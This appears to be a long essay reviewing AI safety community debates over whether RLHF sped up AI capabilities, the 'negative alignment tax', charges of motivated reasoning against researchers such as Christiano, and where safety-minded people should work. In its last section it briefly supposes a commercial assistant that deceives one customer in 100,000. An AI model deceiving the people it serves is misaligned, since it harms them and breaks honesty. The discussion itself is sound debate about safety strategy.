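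The benchmarks that pass Ren and colleagues' test don't measure a single quality called safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused their data and found that the three jailbreak tests agreed with one another, while many of the other low-correlation benchmarks had little in common.

Jailbreak results may also be changing. Ren and colleagues found negative correlations, while Wang and colleagues found +0.08 across 21 models and +0.34 across 41. They used different attacks, and the increase could be chance. But if newer training methods make stronger models harder to trick, a benchmark that counted as pure safety in 2024 might no longer do so, even with the same questions.

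### A negative alignment tax

Some alignment researchers think a link between safety and capability is good news. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post written soon after OpenAI released o1, argues that the best methods would have a negative tax, meaning they would make a model more capable as well as safer. Every company would then adopt them, including those that don't care about safety.

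The post's main example is RLHF. It argues that the large laboratories all use RLHF because they can't compete without it, and that RLHF also makes models less toxic. The same team had surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. Respondents had overestimated their colleagues' hostility to such work.

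The opposite case is adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool by training them on deliberately misleading images. It does well on Hendrycks and Mazeika's questions about capabilities because it lowers ordinary accuracy and takes more computation. They admit that most real image classifiers don't use it for those reasons. Their sheet has a separate box for methods that reduce capability too much to be used under competitive pressure, so an ideal method by their standards would have almost no effect on capability, and there may not be many such methods.

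The post's newest example is weaker. It attributes o1's reasoning ability, and o1's fourfold improvement on a hard jailbreak test, to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning. But DeepSeek got similar reasoning by rewarding only final answers, so while the safety gain may be real, it is not clear that an alignment technique produced it.

One commenter objected that RLHF still has an alignment tax. Labellers reward both helpful and harmless answers, and rewarding helpfulness improves the product. If a company told labellers to ignore harm, the model would probably be at least as capable, and some customers would like it more. On this view, companies adopted RLHF to make models more helpful, and they could drop much of the harmlessness training without losing that benefit. The post's writers replied that RLHF changes a model's behaviour far more than refusals do.

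Another commenter pointed out that money spent on alignment can't be spent on anything else. If a million dollars of alignment work makes a model 2 points better on some measure of usefulness, and a million dollars of better training data makes it 5 points better, the company that chooses alignment is 3 points behind. The alignment tax is negative only if alignment is the best way to spend the money. The authors replied that this might be true for some capabilities.

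A third commenter thought the post was too quick to be optimistic, because alignment work could make today's AI more useful on average while a safe superhuman AI remained harder to build than a dangerous one. For example, a dangerous system might take ten years to build and a safe one fifteen, and a new alignment method might cut these to seven and twelve. Every company would want the method, but the safe system would still come too late, five years after the dangerous one.

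## What was foreseeable, and who can judge

OpenAI's researchers had finished most of their early work on RLHF before anyone proposed a questionnaire or a correlation for testing it. Whether they deserve blame for its side effects depends partly on what they could have known about them at the time. Habryka says he told some of the researchers about them.

### Warnings before ChatGPT

In January 2023 Habryka wrote that he had spent about two years arguing that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models. He said that the people he argued with mostly denied this, and that it was their main disagreement about whether the research was good. He recalled Christiano saying that RLHF was unlikely to have a large commercial effect, because if it did, researchers who cared only about capabilities would already have been working on it.

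Habryka added that he might be misremembering, and that some of these arguments had taken place online and might be worth rereading. Neither man quoted any of them, and Christiano didn't say whether he had made the argument. The evidence for Habryka's warning is therefore his own memory, which he wrote down after ChatGPT had proved him at least partly right.

The reply he remembers was weaker in 2021 than it would be in a crowded market, where an opportunity that nobody has taken probably isn't worth much. Only a few companies then had a language model good enough to be worth fine-tuning. DeepMind was one of them, and Hassabis expected RLHF to fail until Irving's team made it work. If someone in his position could misjudge the method, capabilities researchers' lack of interest was poor evidence that it had little commercial value.

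Other evidence has firmer dates. In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed more work on getting large models to use their abilities as people want, with human feedback as one of the main tools. She answered several objections, including that this looked suspiciously like maximising profit and that it might draw more investment into scaling. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model in its paid service for developers. That June, Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that training on human preferences could easily make models more capable. In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, Daniels-Koch and Freedman wrote that reward models might be hastening dangerous AI.

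By 2022, anyone who followed the field could have known that RLHF made language models easier to sell. Hardly anyone foresaw how much a chatbot would change. Even among OpenAI staff, the highest guess for ChatGPT's first week was 100,000 users. Researchers could have predicted the direction of RLHF's effect but not its size, and the case against RLHF depends a good deal on the size.

Some people inside the companies also had doubts. The commenter who appears to be Leo Gao remembers telling everyone involved in WebGPT that making models more honest by letting them look things up was obviously not a good reason to do the project. Irving has written that safety work at AI companies improves safety and speeds up progress. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were correct in many cases, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day."

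### What Yudkowsky approved

Yudkowsky's reaction to OpenAI's work is the best evidence that the research looked reasonable at the time. One commenter on *What just happened?* reported that Yudkowsky had very much liked the RLHF paper. Another pointed out that he had praised the 2020 paper on summaries, not the original 2017 paper, and that he liked its caution about training too hard against a reward model. Yudkowsky confirmed this and added that people still seldom look for such limits in advance.

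He was therefore praising a measurement, and did not say whether RLHF was a good plan or what it would do for OpenAI's business. The first commenter thought another of Yudkowsky's posts might show that he appreciated the research more broadly. Even if he meant only the measurement, one of the field's harshest critics read the paper closely and publicly praised part of it, when he might have been expected to complain that it would speed up AI. That counts slightly in the researchers' favour, since they could hardly be expected to see a danger that he had missed or thought not worth mentioning.

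### How critics fared

People who objected to the AI companies themselves got less of a hearing. Ngo could find very few discussions of the subject from before ChatGPT. The blogger Scott Alexander had objected to OpenAI early on. Ben Hoffman and Adam Shimi later wrote posts, and Ngo thinks the comments on them show how strongly the community resisted such criticism. When Ngo reread Shimi's post, he found that he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI.

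A commenter who worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018 recalls that the company screened everything its staff said in public, and that controversy led to a stern email or a meeting. The company advised researchers who were asked about existential risk to call such talk alarmism from science fiction. Changing this took months of internal argument. The resistance came mostly from middle managers who didn't know how close AGI might be, not from the top.

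This makes the public record a poor guide to what people believed. If few researchers warned about acceleration, that might be because few expected it or because those who did kept quiet.

### The charge of motivated reasoning

In August 2026, Ngo argued more broadly that the safety community had come to accept a kind of argument nobody can check. A researcher who wants to justify a project can imagine many ways the future might go, or the past might have gone without the project, and will tend to dwell on the ones that make the project look helpful. Ngo thinks the community could have corrected this, but its members were afraid to criticise powerful people and had a strong habit of assuming good faith. Ngo compares such a researcher to a fund manager who admits that the market is in a bubble but promises to sell before it bursts. Both have to predict other people whose decisions depend on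 theirs, and both make the bubble bigger in the meantime.

If the charge is true, a researcher's ability to argue convincingly for a project is only weak evidence that the project is good. Suppose that someone with nothing at stake can find a convincing argument for 90% of good projects and 30% of harmful ones. A listener who thinks a project is equally likely to be good or harmful, and then hears such an argument, should become 75% confident that it is good, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If someone who badly wants to do the work can find a convincing argument for 90% of good projects and 80% of harmful ones, the listener's confidence should rise only to 53%, even if the argument is word for word the same. The researcher's bias doesn't make the argument wrong, but it does mean that listeners have to check each step themselves.

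### Two omissions

Ngo's main example is Christiano's defence of RLHF from January 2023, which he considers far below Christiano's usual standard of reasoning. He cites two omissions. The original version did not mention ChatGPT, which had come out two months earlier. Christiano also never discussed the finding in the InstructGPT paper, which he co-wrote, that labellers preferred a small model to one a hundred times larger. Ngo says that if Christiano thought the result didn't hold up, he should have explained why.

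Ngo is right about ChatGPT. Christiano names it only in a footnote, which he says he added long after writing the post. But he wasn't avoiding the subject, since he discussed it at length with Habryka in the comments, and anyone reading a post about RLHF that month would have had ChatGPT in mind. He did, however, leave it out of a passage arguing that RLHF mattered little to companies' income, even though it was the obvious counterexample.

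The second omission is only partly as Ngo describes it. In his history of the project, Christiano links to the InstructGPT paper as the work of the team that put RLHF into production, but he doesn't mention its results. The comparison Ngo has in mind would not have settled much, because the larger model was GPT-3 without any fine-tuning. Another result in the paper was more relevant to Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, and a careful defence would have addressed it. Labellers preferred models with RLHF to models that had only imitated examples.

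These are real gaps, but they are weak evidence of bias. Christiano also volunteered a strong objection to his own case and admitted that he had badly misjudged how large a model debate would need. Someone determined to defend a conclusion would probably have left those out too. Ngo gives him some credit for writing a retrospective at all, which hardly any of the field's other leaders have done.

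Christiano was presumably still bound by a promise not to disparage OpenAI when he wrote his defence of RLHF, because OpenAI did not waive most such promises until 2024. He later confirmed, in the discussion of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, that he had signed the company's standard exit agreement, which included the promise. He had not said so publicly before. He disagreed with a critical account of what the agreement meant in law and in practice, and said he had owned no OpenAI shares when he joined the government's standards institute and still owned none.

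It does not seem to have silenced him. He told Habryka in 2023 that it was reasonable to think releasing ChatGPT had been a really destructive decision. But many former employees had promised not to criticise OpenAI, and readers who took the lack of criticism from them as a sign that the company was behaving well did not know about those promises.

Christiano, Irving and Amodei do not seem to have published full replies to Ngo. Christiano did not mention RLHF in his statement on joining the board, which came out a few weeks after Ngo's essay. Ngo has continued to look at present-day work in the same series. In it, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists four current strategies that seem likely to repeat old mistakes. They include building automated alignment researchers and trusting Anthropic as much as people once trusted OpenAI.

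### Bias or disagreement

Several commenters thought Ngo attributed too much to bias. One argued that people who disagree about the facts will make very different choices without deceiving themselves. For example, someone who thinks AI systems will do 90% of alignment research can sensibly accept work that advances capabilities more than alignment, because they expect the resulting AI to make up the difference. Someone who cares more about how good the future is than about the chance of surviving to see it may also worry less about the speed of AI progress.

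Both explanations fit the same arguments, so we can't tell from the arguments alone which is right. How people respond when the facts change is more useful evidence. Christiano's record on this is mixed. He readily agreed with Habryka about the amount of investment once he understood what Habryka was counting, but he stands by nearly all of his original case.

Another commenter objected that the people Ngo criticises think faster progress is bad in itself but that other benefits can outweigh it. To show that they failed by their own standards, Ngo would have to weigh the harm against the benefits, not just show that they sped AI up. Ngo answered that he can't, because the benefits depend on counterfactuals that nobody can evaluate. He relies instead on signs that the reasoning was skewed, such as people claiming, without saying how, that things would otherwise have been worse. The commenter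 accepted that this kind of argument could work, but was not persuaded that it worked against Christiano's post.

One of Ngo's supporters made a charge that would be easier for historians to check, at least in part, because it depends on what people wrote and when. The supporter argued that people should lose some credibility, however things turn out, if they set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, mostly advanced capabilities, and then said their real aim was to put careful people in charge. The commenter replied that the second aim was not new, since MIRI had long talked about a careful group using advanced AI to take some decisive action that would make the world safe. The commenter also thought the charge might fit Anthropic's founders better than the community as a whole.

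### Safety bought with speed

Ngo's critics also argue that the community may have made AI safer at each level of capability, even while speeding it up. One went further and said that research that produces a unit of capability for every unit of safety still improves on the present situation.

This is less strange than it sounds. Suppose the field makes 100 units of capability progress and 5 units of safety progress a year, and AI becomes dangerous at 1,000 units of capability. That happens after ten years, when safety has reached 50. A project that adds 20 units of each brings the danger forward by about ten weeks, in which everyone else would have made one unit of safety progress. Safety is then 50 − 1 + 20 = 69 when the danger arrives. In general, a project helps by this measure if

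$$\frac{\Delta S}{\Delta C} > \frac{s}{c}$$

where Δ*S* and Δ*C* are the safety and capability that the project adds, and *s* and *c* are what the rest of the field adds in a year. Here the project needs only one unit of safety for every 20 of capability.

The measure is hard to apply because nobody has a unit of safety. If the same project added only half a unit, it would do harm, but a researcher who overestimated it as two units would think it did good. One reply to the commenter said it is not obvious that the world would be better off if Anthropic hired one more person for its alignment team and one more for its capabilities team. It added that well-meaning people can easily overrate the safety half of their own work. The measure also ignores what else the world might have done with the ten weeks.

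### How strict to be

Ngo wants the community to treat any argument that relies on a very hard-to-evaluate counterfactual as a rationalisation, unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity. Being willing to report an employer's bad behaviour would count, as would publicly criticising a boss's harmful research plan.

The commenter who had asked Ngo to weigh harms against benefits objected to this rule. The commenter agreed that rationalisation is probably common, but said that a community enforcing the rule would need too much conformity and would exclude too many plans that might be good. Ngo answered that people who can't find a better strategy should sit on a beach rather than contribute to something they can't steer. The commenter thought this would be a loss, because they believed the field's work did much more good than harm.

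The rule is also hard to apply because the people who know a researcher's integrity best are usually friends or colleagues. Ngo's own position shows how hard it is to find a neutral judge. One commenter pointed out that his criticism had won him status and approval, perhaps more than he had at OpenAI. Ngo agreed that people should be more sceptical of him because he recommends sacrifices while enjoying money and prestige that he gained partly by working there.

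Another commenter doubted that distrust of rationalisation leads to Ngo's conclusions. The commenter argued that someone who fears fooling themselves should prefer standard methods that others can check, such as ordinary economics, and that those are the methods of estimating marginal effects that Ngo blames. The commenter concluded that at least one of the two of them might have the argument backwards.

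### Saying in advance what would change your mind

Ngo also recommends that people publicly state the beliefs their decisions rest on, then admit it if those beliefs prove false or explain why they no longer matter. He prefers that individuals do this, because nobody in particular is responsible for a group statement. He argues that if Amodei had publicly said Anthropic did not intend to push the frontier of capabilities, employees and outsiders would have known how to respond when it did. He notes that no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over that change.

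This seems the most useful of the proposals. Nobody can directly test the claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway, only predictions that follow from it. In 2020, for example, Christiano could have predicted that some company without former OpenAI staff would be using RLHF on language models by the end of 2022. Habryka later said he knew of no such company. Christiano could still have argued that somebody would have started soon afterwards, but he would have had to say so, and readers could have counted his original prediction as wrong.

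The proposal works badly when the person who makes a prediction also judges whether it came true. Ngo told a commenter that he wanted to concentrate on agent foundations, the theory of what goals and agents are, because he was making so much progress on it. He said he would reconsider if he hadn't made significant progress by the end of 2026. Most people don't set a deadline, but Ngo will decide for himself what counts as significant.

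### Choosing for more people than yourself

Ngo's rule is to choose as if you were choosing for a much wider group than yourself, because other people may copy you or reason the same way, and because your actions help set the field's norms. He adds that underestimating your influence is worse than overestimating it, because if you underestimate it, your choices matter more than you think. People who followed the rule would be less likely to join a harmful organisation to restrain it, or to race because they think they are the good side.

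One commenter used the same principle to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that if everyone who fears AI leaves the companies building it, only people who don't fear it will remain. The conclusion depends on who belongs to the imagined group, because if it included every AI researcher, nobody would build the dangerous system. The principle is still a good reason not to believe that your own contribution makes no difference, but it doesn't settle whether a researcher should take a particular job.

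### Working outside the companies

There is more agreement than one might expect about where people concerned with AI safety should work. Marks, who works at Anthropic, thinks that speeding up a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be the best way for anyone to improve the world. He recommends several independent research groups and the American and British government institutes that test AI, but also safety teams at the companies. He doubts that safety-minded employees will keep much political influence, since companies will need them less as AI does more of the research. Another commenter thought most of Anthropic's technical staff would do more good working for an outside evaluator or a government.

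Ngo gives Christiano and Irving some credit for moving to government, but not much, because they exchanged one kind of power for another. Christiano's return to OpenAI as a director of its nonprofit is harder to judge. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will sit on the committee that oversees safety across the company, and will take no part in government work on OpenAI or on testing models. A commenter quoted an agreement with California's attorney general under which the committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Another pointed out that most of the danger comes from training models and using them internally, before any release.

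A former OpenAI employee, evidently Ngo, objected that Christiano was in effect promising not to speak honestly about AI companies. The former employee gave up his membership of Constellation, a Berkeley centre where many safety researchers work, because of Christiano's influence there. Someone replied that it might make sense for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and lose their public voice while others stay independent. This division is reasonable as long as the public knows who has given up what. Christiano wrote in his *Personal statement* that people should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. This is also a good way to judge directors.

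### Leaving useful safety work to the companies

The last proposal is for safety researchers to avoid problems that companies will fix for commercial reasons. It rests on the commenter Raemon's argument to Marks that solving such problems early gains nothing.

One reply was that this confuses two degrees of visibility. A fault may be obvious enough for a company to spend money on it, but not obvious enough for the world to pause until it is solved. A company might be satisfied once its assistant deceives only one customer in 100,000, but that rate could be far too high for a system that runs a power grid. The reply accepted a weaker version of the argument, that researchers make less difference where companies already have a reason to act. Researchers could do more by making hidden problems visible, giving companies and governments a reason to act on those too.

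Marks partly agrees. He says researchers with no special interest in safety can often do commercially useful alignment work. But he thinks safety researchers should do some of it, because otherwise they will overlook simple fixes and won't know how to put a new method into a product when it matters.

He also suggests a test for researchers who worry that they are really helping their employer win: would they be glad for every AI developer to read their results? Marks has been publishing less. Some of his work is too mundane to write up, some involves company secrets, and some would make models more valuable, so publishing it would mean a fight with colleagues who care more about the commercial race. He had compared people in his position to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that the army will also fight better. Ngo liked the comparison and said that such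 engineers would have trouble publishing too.
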